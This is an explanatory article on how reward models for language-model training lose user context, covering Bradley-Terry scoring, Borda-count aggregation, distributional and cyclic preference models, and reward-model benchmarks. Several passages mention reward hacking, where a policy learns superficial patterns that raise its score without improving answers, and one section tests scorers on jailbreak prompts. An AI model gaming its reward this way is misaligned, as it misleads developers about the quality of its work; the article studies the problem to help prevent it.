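# Why reward models miss nuance and context in what users want from open-ended tasks

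## What a reward model is and how it is used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and a response and returns a score. Developers of language models use the score as a stand-in for human judgement, both to train a model and to choose among several of its responses. A reward model works well if it gives the highest scores to the responses people would prefer.

Which response people prefer can depend on who is asking. A patient at home with a headache who asks "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" needs one plain figure, a warning that many cold remedies contain the same drug, and advice on what to do after taking too much. A doctor asking the same question on a ward round probably knows the figure and wants to know how to adjust it for someone who weighs 40 kg or has a damaged liver. Each would find the other's answer poor, and the wording doesn't show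 which of them is asking. The *context* of a request is the set of facts about the user, the purpose or the setting that can change which response is better. Reward models often lose this context, starting with how developers build them.

### The training pipeline

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes a procedure that much later work has followed in outline. The company wanted GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next word of internet text, to follow instructions. It hired 40 contractors as labellers. They first wrote examples of good answers, mostly to prompts that customers had submitted, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labellers then ranked several model-written responses to each prompt in a larger set, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which responses they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model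 so that its responses received higher scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the output of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The usual reason for having labellers compare answers instead of writing more good ones, as the researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, is that judging is much easier than writing. Someone who could never produce a good answer can often still pick the better of two. The standard unit of data is therefore the *preference pair*, two responses to one prompt with a label for the preferred one. Some labelling interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work on Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better"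 to "B is much better". But Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the judgement to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The label also doesn't record the reason for the preference.

The InstructGPT labellers were not the customers who had written the prompts. A labeller judging answers to the paracetamol question has to imagine who is asking and pick the answer that suits that person. The dataset records that choice but not the imagined asker. Context that shaped a label but is missing from the data given to the reward model is called *hidden context*. OpenAI acknowledged that its procedure captured the preferences of the labellers and of the researchers who instructed them.

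Once a reward model exists, developers can use it without changing the language model at all. They sample N responses to a prompt, score each one and keep the highest, a method called *best-of-N*. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself, which in this role has the name *policy*. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

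average of [ r(x, y) / c ] − KL(policy, reference)

where x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy and r(x, y) is its score. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the one that training started from. It works as a leash: without it the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The constant c sets the leash's length, and a small c lets the score pull the policy further.

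### From comparisons to a score

Labellers supply choices, while the pipeline needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it as the basis of standard reward modelling. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

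p(A over B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices probable. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Suppose the reward model gives the plain answer about paracetamol (A) a score of 1.2 and the clinical answer (B) a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly.

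Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73 and the same loss. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons do not show whether a 1.2 on a drug question is as good as a 1.2 on a poem. The later steps also mostly depend on differences between scores for the same prompt. Best-of-N, for example, picks the same winner if every score for a prompt rises by 100. Some training methods explicitly subtract the part the scores share. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, describes sampling several attempts at each agent task and rewarding each attempt by how far it beats the group's average.

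The formula has no term for the user. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, so if the patient and the doctor type the same words, A gets 1.2 and B gets 0.2 for both of them, and the model predicts a 73% chance that each will prefer A, the plain answer. If the patient would always choose A and the doctor always B, no pair of scores can be right for both. More data of the same kind or a larger reward model would not fix this.

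If the prompt instead includes "I'm the registrar on a liver ward", the information is in x, and a scorer that still ranks the plain answer first has failed to learn something it could have learned. This fault calls for better training, but in a table of errors it can look identical to one that calls for more information.

Even for a single user, a reward model combines many things into one score. Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's culture and the layout of the labelling screen. The traditional justification for using a single score is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for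 the judgements in RLHF, which shift during labelling, change with the framing and can even be circular. Without these conditions, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a single score can represent the preferences, but the InstructGPT result is decent evidence that a rough score can still do a lot of good.

### Four kinds of scorer

Different kinds of systems can produce the r in the formula. The original kind is the *scalar reward model*, a language model whose output layer is replaced so that it produces one number instead of a next word. It runs quickly, but its score comes without an explanation.

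A *generative reward model* writes a critique, then a verdict or score. Developers usually train it on whether the verdict matches the human label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes this approach for assuming that correct verdicts come with sound reasoning. An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to do the same job, scoring or comparing responses without special training.

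The third kind is *implicit*. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which *Writer-R1* (2026) lists as an alternative to learning a reward, trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate scorer. There is still a reward hidden in the arithmetic. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/c), up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r gives

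r(x, y) = c · log( policy(y given x) / reference(y given x) ) + a term for the prompt alone

and because only differences matter, the last term cancels. Developers can put the policy's own probabilities straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. The user is as absent as before.

Finally, a *rubric reward* comes from a checklist of written criteria. A judge model marks the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes this sum as Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where w_k is the weight on criterion c_k and s is the mark. For the patient's question, one criterion might be "warns about cold remedies that contain paracetamol".

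### Which tasks need a learned scorer

Many tasks don't need a learned reward model. Clay and colleagues use a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117, so a few lines of code can extract the final number from a response and return 1 if it is 117 and 0 otherwise. Programming tasks work the same way, with unit tests (short programs that run the code and check its output) instead of an answer key. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such *verifiable rewards* wherever they are available, because a program returns the same score every time and needs very little computation, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit.

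An *open-ended task*, such as writing an essay, has many acceptable answers, and nobody can write a program that checks which is best. Lambert illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish; there is no answer key for which is better. *TIGER* (2026), a project that trains models to propose research ideas, faces the same difficulty because no single test of correctness captures what a given researcher finds worth pursuing.

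A single request often has one part that code can check and another that is open-ended. If the prompt is "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase", code can check for capital letters but can't judge the description. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may want to reward a maths response for style, consistency or length as well as for a correct answer. The count is 117 whoever asks for it, but a twelve-year-old and a number theorist would want different explanations of why, which makes the maths problem an open-ended task too.

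### How current training combines the signals

In practice, developers combine several of these rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on weighted signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification, and whether users like them. Developers also have to choose the weights, and OpenAI calls choosing the right set of signals "a difficult question".

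*GLM-5* gives the clearest account of why a lab would combine several kinds of reward. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models, which assign one score to a finished response, give steady signals and train efficiently, but they are easier to *hack*: the policy learns superficial patterns that raise the score without improving the answers. Generative reward models are harder to hack but noisier. Z.ai uses all three, and adds responses written by human experts as references for style, because training only on model-written text tended to converge on verbose, formulaic prose. This addition suggests that the three kinds of reward together did not teach the policy enough about good writing.

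The Chinese lab StepFun handles verifiable and non-verifiable tasks separately. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that for non-verifiable tasks, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and gives its confidence that the new one would win. StepFun uses the 1952 Bradley-Terry formula to convert this confidence into a win rate, which serves as the reward. It penalizes length and gives zero reward to any response with fabricated citations. While the reward model is being trained, a second model checks its written reasoning and cuts the reward when a correct preference rests on flawed logic. In a short test, this check raised results on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

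DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the lab dropped scalar reward models and now uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as the generative reward model on data that comes with rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and write at the same time. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations because the model can generalise from its own reasoning. For a question like the paracetamol one, the reward then depends heavily on the model's own inference about who is asking.

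The order in which rewards are used matters, as well as their mixture. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with imitation, then uses the rewards that are hardest to game (maths and code), and leaves preference-based RLHF until last so that the policy has less time to exploit it. On Arena-Hard v2, which measures how often a model's answers win comparisons, the final stage raised the win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. The rise on hard general prompts was smaller, from 83.1% to 89.1%. Rufus-Air beat Z.ai's own release of GLM-4.5-Air, trained from the same base model, on every benchmark in the comparison except creative writing, where Z.ai's release scored 60.3%. The stage-by-stage results include no creative-writing score from before the last two stages, so it is unclear whether the earlier training on checkable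 tasks had made the writing worse or it had never been strong.

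## What is lost when many people's preferences become one number

A reward model can fit its training labels perfectly and still put the wrong answer first, because hidden context shaped the labels.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is *basic* if the person making it means it to hold in every conceivable circumstance, and *non-basic* otherwise. "The plain answer about paracetamol is better" is non-basic, because someone who says it would take it back if they learned that the question came from a liver ward. Pitis and colleagues think many, perhaps most, of labellers' comparisons are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a technical question depends on the user's education, and the better answer about etiquette depends on where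 the user lives. A preference dataset stores these judgements in the same format as ones that hold for everybody.

### A near tie that describes no one

To make this precise, Pitis and colleagues separate what a user wants from what the user types. An *intent* i is the full want, a prompt x is a partial description of it, and the utility u(i, y) measures how good response y is for that intent. A labeller reads the prompt, infers an intent and compares the two responses with that intent in mind:

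p(A over B, given i) = sigmoid( u(i, A) − u(i, B) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the intent in place of the prompt. People can send the same prompt with different intents, so one natural way to define a response's utility for a prompt is to average its utility over the mix of intents behind that prompt.

Suppose 70% of the people who ask about paracetamol prefer the plain answer by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer the technical answer by 4 units. On average the technical answer is ahead by 0.5, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Now collect labels from the same people. Someone in the majority picks the plain answer with probability sigmoid(1), or 0.731, and someone in the minority picks it with probability sigmoid(−4), or 0.018. Pooled together, the share of labels for the plain answer is

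0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

The score gap that reproduces this share is log(0.517 / 0.483), about 0.07 in favour of the plain answer. With this gap, the model predicts that 51.7% of labels favour the plain answer, which matches the data exactly. But the other answer has the higher mean utility, and the near tie doesn't describe anyone in the population. Most people clearly prefer one answer, and the rest very strongly prefer the other.

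Best-of-N returns the higher-scoring answer however small the margin, so a gap of 0.07 is enough to give everyone the plain answer. Reinforcement learning can also amplify the gap. Under the e^(r/c) rule for the ideal policy, a gap of 0.07 multiplies the odds of the plain answer by about four when the leash constant c is 0.05, and by roughly a thousand when c is 0.01. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that strong optimisation can magnify small aggregation errors in this way.

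The gap also depends on how consistent the labellers are. If every labeller always chose the answer with the higher utility for them, 70% of the labels would favour the plain answer and the fitted gap would be 0.85, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

A better algorithm can't recover the missing 0.5 from the same labels. A second population in which everyone prefers the plain answer by 0.07 would produce the same 51.7%, but there the plain answer has the higher mean utility. Halpern and colleagues show that such pairs of populations exist whenever the formula that turns utility differences into choices is not linear, even with one prompt and two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more broadly that even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can recover the order of mean utilities in every case.

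Mean utility is a debatable target. Using it means assuming that one unit is worth the same to a patient as to a doctor, and it lets a small group with strong preferences outweigh a large group with mild ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues use it as a well-understood standard, but they also say that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The choice of target matters much less if the system can tell who is asking. If each person's less-liked answer counts as zero, giving everyone the plain answer yields an average of 0.7 units, giving everyone the technical answer yields 1.2, and giving each person the answer that suits them yields 1.9.

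### The voting rule inside the loss

Different people asking the same question are only one source of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include datasets that merge labels made under different instructions, facts available to the labeller but not to the model (such as the date), and lapses of judgement. They prove that in all these cases Bradley-Terry training combines the conflicting labels by a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

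The Borda count is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. For a reward model, the Borda count of a response is the probability that a random labeller prefers it to a random alternative. According to the theorem, the fitted scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts if labels are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give each response any score.

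Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. Written out, this condition is

average over z of sigmoid( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y over z)

where z runs over all the candidate responses, P(y over z) is the share of labels that favour y, and a response against itself counts as a half. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this identity in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

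Borda counts how often a response wins and ignores how much each win matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority avoid a small inconvenience, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college. Halpern and colleagues add an old complaint that Borda favours bland responses which nearly everyone finds acceptable over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

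The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the pool. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer the plain answer, so it wins if there are only two answers and everyone chooses without noise. Now suppose the language model also produces two slightly sloppier copies of the technical answer, and everyone agrees that the original is better than its copies. The plain answer beats each of its three rivals 70% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.70. The technical answer loses to the plain one but always beats its copies, for a count of (0.3 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.77. It now comes first, although 70% of people still prefer the plain answer to every version of it. This could easily happen in practice because language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones in the pool, but developers must then decide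 how to measure similarity.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The plain answer would win all three contests here, and the data would contain no record of the 30% who wanted the technical answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, despite hidden context, a fitted reward model still ranks responses by mean utility if the hidden differences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. Tired or careless labelling may come close to this, but the differences between a doctor and a patient don't, because the labeller's role raises the utility of one answer and lowers that of the other.

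Real reward models can also fail to match the Borda ranking. The theorem lets each response's score vary independently, but a neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so a change that improves one comparison can worsen another. Halpern and colleagues go through a proof that a linear reward model can rank A below B even when every labeller prefers A. Borda also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. A doctor who wants technical answers to win could mark the plain answer as worse than a bad one.

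Collecting more than one comparison from each person would recover some of what pooling loses. With only one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposite preferences. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the mix of types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more responses instead of separate pairs. Rankings like those the InstructGPT labellers made could therefore help, but developers often break rankings into pairs for training. If those pairs don't identify the labeller, the link between one person's choices is lost.

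### Two ways to be wrong about a user

A developer who knew the exact mix of preferences would know that, say, 30% of askers want the technical answer, but not whether a particular asker does. Pitis and colleagues therefore split a reward model's error into error from misjudging the context and error from misjudging the preference within a context.

Let Δ be the true utility gap between two responses to a prompt, and let Δ_z be the gap for people in context z, such as "patient" or "doctor". If p(z) is the share of askers in each context, then Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z. Mark the reward model's estimates with a prime, so that Δ′ = Σ p′(z) Δ′_z. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Σ p(z) Δ′_z:

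Δ − Δ′ = Σ p(z) [ Δ_z − Δ′_z ] + Σ Δ′_z [ p(z) − p′(z) ]

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|Δ − Δ′| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ′_z| + Σ |Δ′_z| |p(z) − p′(z)|

The first sum after the ≤ sign is the error in judging what people in each context prefer. The second is the error in judging how common each context is, and this error counts more in contexts where people's preference is strong.

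In the paracetamol example, the true gap is +1 for patients and −4 for doctors, where a plus sign favours the plain answer, and the overall gap is −0.5. Suppose a model has both gaps right but puts the share of patients at 85% instead of 70%. Its estimate of the overall gap is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = +0.25, and the error of 0.75 comes entirely from inferring the context. Another model might have the right share but put the gap for doctors at −2. Its estimate is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1, and the error of 0.6 comes entirely from judging preferences. Both estimates have the wrong sign, so both models put the plain answer first, but the first model needs better evidence about who is asking and the second needs better training on what doctors want.

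For a single user, the bound becomes the model's error in the true context plus the difference between its estimates for the true and guessed contexts. If the model's estimates are exact for both groups but it misclassifies a doctor as a patient, the first term is 0 and the second is |−4 − 1| = 5, so the bound comes entirely from the wrong guess.

The bound gives only an upper limit on error, measured against mean utility. It also assumes that the reward model estimates the mix of contexts, although ordinary training never produces such an estimate. It can still help decide where to spend labelling money. With no context, all the error comes from judging preferences. A context as detailed as "the preferred response is the following text" makes the judgement trivial, but inferring that context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues expect a useful middle ground, because a prompt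 probably has far fewer relevant contexts than possible responses, and one fact about a user can settle many comparisons. They suggest paying people to write down the missing context instead of ranking more responses to ambiguous prompts. This would work only if reward models judge well once they have the context, which the same researchers tested with pairs of responses whose preferred answer changes with the context.

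Writing the context down would also let developers choose the voting rule deliberately. Training on pooled labels uses Borda count by default. With separate preferences for patients and doctors, a developer could keep Borda count, average utilities, or pick a jury of users to represent.

### Scores that record disagreement

If labels don't come with contexts, a reward model can still represent the disagreement among them. In the *distributional preference learning* of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response. One version outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, and another assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. Starting from this more general form loses nothing, since ordinary Bradley-Terry training is a special case of it under particular assumptions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*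 (2026) shows this for a similar family of models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried it on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels mark the more helpful response and the other half mark the more harmless one. Merging the halves hides which instruction a labeller was following. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. In the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the merged data. The drop shows that the models had detected signs of the hidden instruction without any label for it.

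The spread can also guide decisions. On *jailbreak* prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the merged data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. The researchers then ranked responses by the pessimistic end of the spread, the score that 99% of the distribution lies above. In the fixed-values version, this cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the same model's average score gave 32%, worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the pessimistic rule. That rule makes sense for dangerous requests. For the paracetamol question, it would favor an answer that nobody strongly dislikes, which may be neither what a patient wants nor what a doctor wants.

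Opinion about an answer may have two peaks, which a bell curve can't represent because it has only one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the reward model's usual output layer with a small diffusion model, the kind of system that many image generators use. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a score remains. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can take any shape. The researchers compared these scores with several people's ratings of the same response on a scale of 0 to 4. The scores formed separate clusters in 63% of cases where some people rated the response low and others rated it high, but also in 38% of cases where the human ratings lay within a point of each other. Separate clusters are therefore only a rough sign that people disagree.

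On standard benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model averaged 66.2%, against 62.3% for ArmoRM, a conventional model trained on the same data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which gives a single score but was trained on far more data, reached 76.9%, so giving one score instead of a spread isn't the main thing limiting results on these tests. The diffusion model's spread of scores was most useful when the model could decline to judge. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the researchers dropped the 30% of cases it was least certain about. When the model had to choose every time, marking down responses with a wide spread added at most 0.4 points.

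This uncertainty differs from the kind caused by too little data. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate portions of a dataset labeled by a language model. Averaged together, the five were wrong on 24% of new comparisons, but on 41% of the tenth where they disagreed most. More labels should reduce disagreement between the models, but not between patients and doctors. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that their spread of scores would remain even with infinite data.

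A distributional score does not solve the original problem of choosing an answer. The patient and the doctor type the same words, so a given answer gets the same spread of scores for both, and Wang and colleagues average that spread to rank responses. The bell-curve and fixed-values models also draw the two responses' scores independently during training, so they can represent that both paracetamol answers are controversial, but not that the people who like one are the people who dislike the other. A wide spread might be a good cue for a chatbot to ask "Are you a clinician?", but the chatbot still needs the user's reply to know which answer to rank higher.

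### When preferences go in circles

A single score also forces all the responses into one ranking. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. A group's preferences don't always follow this rule, even when each member's do.

Suppose a third, mixed answer about paracetamol gives the plain figure first and then the clinical detail. From best to worst, a patient ranks the answers plain, mixed, technical. A doctor ranks them mixed, technical, plain. A nursing student who finds the mixed answer rambling ranks them technical, plain, mixed. Two of the three people prefer plain to mixed, two prefer mixed to technical, and two prefer technical to plain. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and all three answers have the same Borda count, so a Bradley-Terry model gives them the same score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the same effect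 in language models' own choices, where pooling answers that follow several consistent orderings can make a model look incoherent. One person's preferences can also form a cycle if different qualities stand out in different comparisons.

*General preference models* can represent a cycle. They give each response a list of numbers (a vector) and compute a preference score from the two vectors, so that the score for A against B is always the negative of the score for B against A. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle and the score is the sine of the angle between two points. If three responses are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next around the circle with probability sigmoid(0.87), or about 0.70.

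Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that this design can't always represent an answer that beats all the others. A fourth answer that beat all three would have to lie less than half a turn ahead of each, and no point on the circle does. Adding dimensions fixes this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle that no single answer can beat. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the circular part, so that a clearly better answer can beat every other.

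The gains so far are small. On RewardBench 2, where most tasks involve picking the one good response out of four, a Bradley-Terry model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.10%, the best general preference model scored 70.08%, and the hybrid scored 70.95%. On the smaller Gemma 2B, the scores were 55.93%, 56.40% and 57.63%, in the same order. Preference cycles are unlikely when each question has one right answer, so these results don't show how much the extra flexibility would help on open-ended requests.

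A model of cyclic preferences also needs a different training goal, because there may be no best response. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, that policy picks each answer a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when nothing keeps the policy close to the starting model, this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee on mean utility for a method that sees one anonymous comparison per person, and that Bradley-Terry training can do worse. But the guarantee covers only the average, and the doctor still gets the doctor's favourite answer one time in three, by chance. In the earlier two-answer example, which has no cycle, the plain answer wins 51.7% of comparisons, so Nash learning gives it to everyone, as the single score did.

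The flexibility can also require more labels. In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues analyzed a toy case with K responses and n labels for every pair, in which a single score per response accurately describes everyone's preferences. A reward model can estimate each response's score using the labels from all K − 1 pairs that include it, while a fully general estimator learns each pair separately from its n labels. With the same labels, the upper bound on the general estimator's worst error is larger by a factor that grows like √K. For 50 responses and 100 labels per pair, at 95% confidence, their formulas limit the worst error in any predicted preference to about 0.05 for the reward model and 0.23 for the general estimator. The general estimator would need roughly 18 times as many labels to match the smaller bound.

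These figures compare upper bounds, not measured errors, and the toy case favours the reward model by assuming there are no cycles to miss. Practical general preference models also share parameters across responses, so they don't learn every pair from scratch. The gap between the bounds is still a reason to check that a cycle is real before modelling it. In the paracetamol example, recording whether the asker is a patient, a doctor or a student would remove the cycle, because each of them has an ordinary ranking that a single score can represent.

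## How reward models are tested and what score is possible

Researchers usually test a reward model on preference pairs it did not train on. The model scores each response separately, and it gets the pair right if the preferred response has the higher score. The share of pairs it gets right is its *pairwise accuracy*, and random guessing would give 50%. Judge models that read both responses together may favour whichever comes first, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test on legal questions, shows them each pair in both orders and averages the two results.

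A reward model's score depends heavily on which pairs of answers are in the test. If the test includes the two paracetamol answers and labels the plain one as preferred, a reward model that scores the answer doctors want higher loses a point.

### Tests with a right answer

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built the first widely used public test of reward models, *RewardBench*. Until then, researchers had mostly tested on held-back parts of older preference datasets, where human raters often disagreed. They wanted pairs of responses in which one was worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug, a wrong fact or an answer to the wrong question. They collected 2,985 prompts covering chat, trick questions, safety, and maths and code. In the paper's results, the top seven models scored from 78.7% to 89.0% overall. The overall score also included the older datasets at half weight, and the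 models were much harder to tell apart on those, with the same seven scoring from 71.4% to 75.3%.

Many RewardBench pairs set a strong model's response against a weak model's, so a reward model could choose correctly by recognising the strong model's style. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both responses for most prompts and put a small error in one. In one example, the correct response described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one described it as an illustration of entanglement. A reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, then gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.

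Each RM-Bench response comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "hard" because the wrong response has the more elaborate style, three are "easy" because the correct one does, and three have matching styles. The top-ranked model in October 2024 got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right, 74.7% of those with matching styles and 46.6% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%.

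*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed the prompts and scoring used in the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from unpublished conversations with chatbots, so reward models were less likely to have trained on them. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, and the model has to score the right one highest. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of these prompts. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

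The Ties section of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Ties comes closer to an open-ended task than anything else in the three tests, but its right answers, such as "red" and "green", are equally good for everyone.

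The designers deliberately left out matters of taste. Malik and colleagues wanted to avoid prescribing subjective preferences, and dropped "subjective matters" and "underspecified queries" from their categories for safety prompts. For RM-Bench's chat section, Liu, Yao and colleagues removed 286 prompts unrelated to factual knowledge. A question like the one about paracetamol, where the best answer depends on who is asking, doesn't fit any of these tests.

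### Where the scores stand

Reward models have since become very good at these tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025) reported a model that scored 97.8% on RewardBench, 96.0% on RM-Bench and 86.5% on RewardBench 2. It scored 93.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, about double the 2024 leader's score. The model has only 8 billion parameters and uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The improvement came from the training data, which included 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked, plus others whose labels the researchers had reversed.

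*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) still has this model at the top of its RM-Bench table. The model's weakest subject on RewardBench 2 was following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where it scored 67.8%. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reported 55.0% on the same subset for a small judge model that can use tools, against 41.9% for the next best model, but its comparison left out Skywork's model. None of these comparisons includes the frontier chat models of late 2026, which may do better as judges. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 89.8% on maths, higher than every specialised reward model in Malik and colleagues' table.

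A high score on one test is weak evidence of general skill. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, their scores on newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes did not change. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 came from the same base model or had very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after training.

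### The ceiling that disagreement sets

A reward model may not be able to score 100% on a test that uses people's votes instead of checkable errors. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the plainer of two answers about paracetamol. A reward model with no information about the rater can do no better than pick that answer and be right 70% of the time. Its highest possible score on the whole test is the average size of the majority across all the pairs of answers.

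Researchers rarely publish how large the majority was for each pair of responses. They more often report *agreement*, the chance *a* that two raters choose the same response. If 70% of raters prefer the plain answer and 30% prefer the technical one, two random raters both choose the plain answer 49% of the time and the technical one 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time.

Agreement doesn't determine the ceiling, but it does put limits on it. Let d be the majority's lead on a pair, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. The two shares are then (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2, and

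ceiling on the pair = (1 + d) / 2

agreement on the pair = [(1 + d)/2]² + [(1 − d)/2]² = (1 + d²) / 2

Averaged over all pairs, agreement of a means that the average of d² is 2a − 1. The ceiling depends on the average of d itself. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the average of d is at least 2a − 1 and the ceiling is at least a. And since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, the average of d is at most √(2a − 1). Together,

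a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals a if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches the upper limit if every pair splits in the same proportion.

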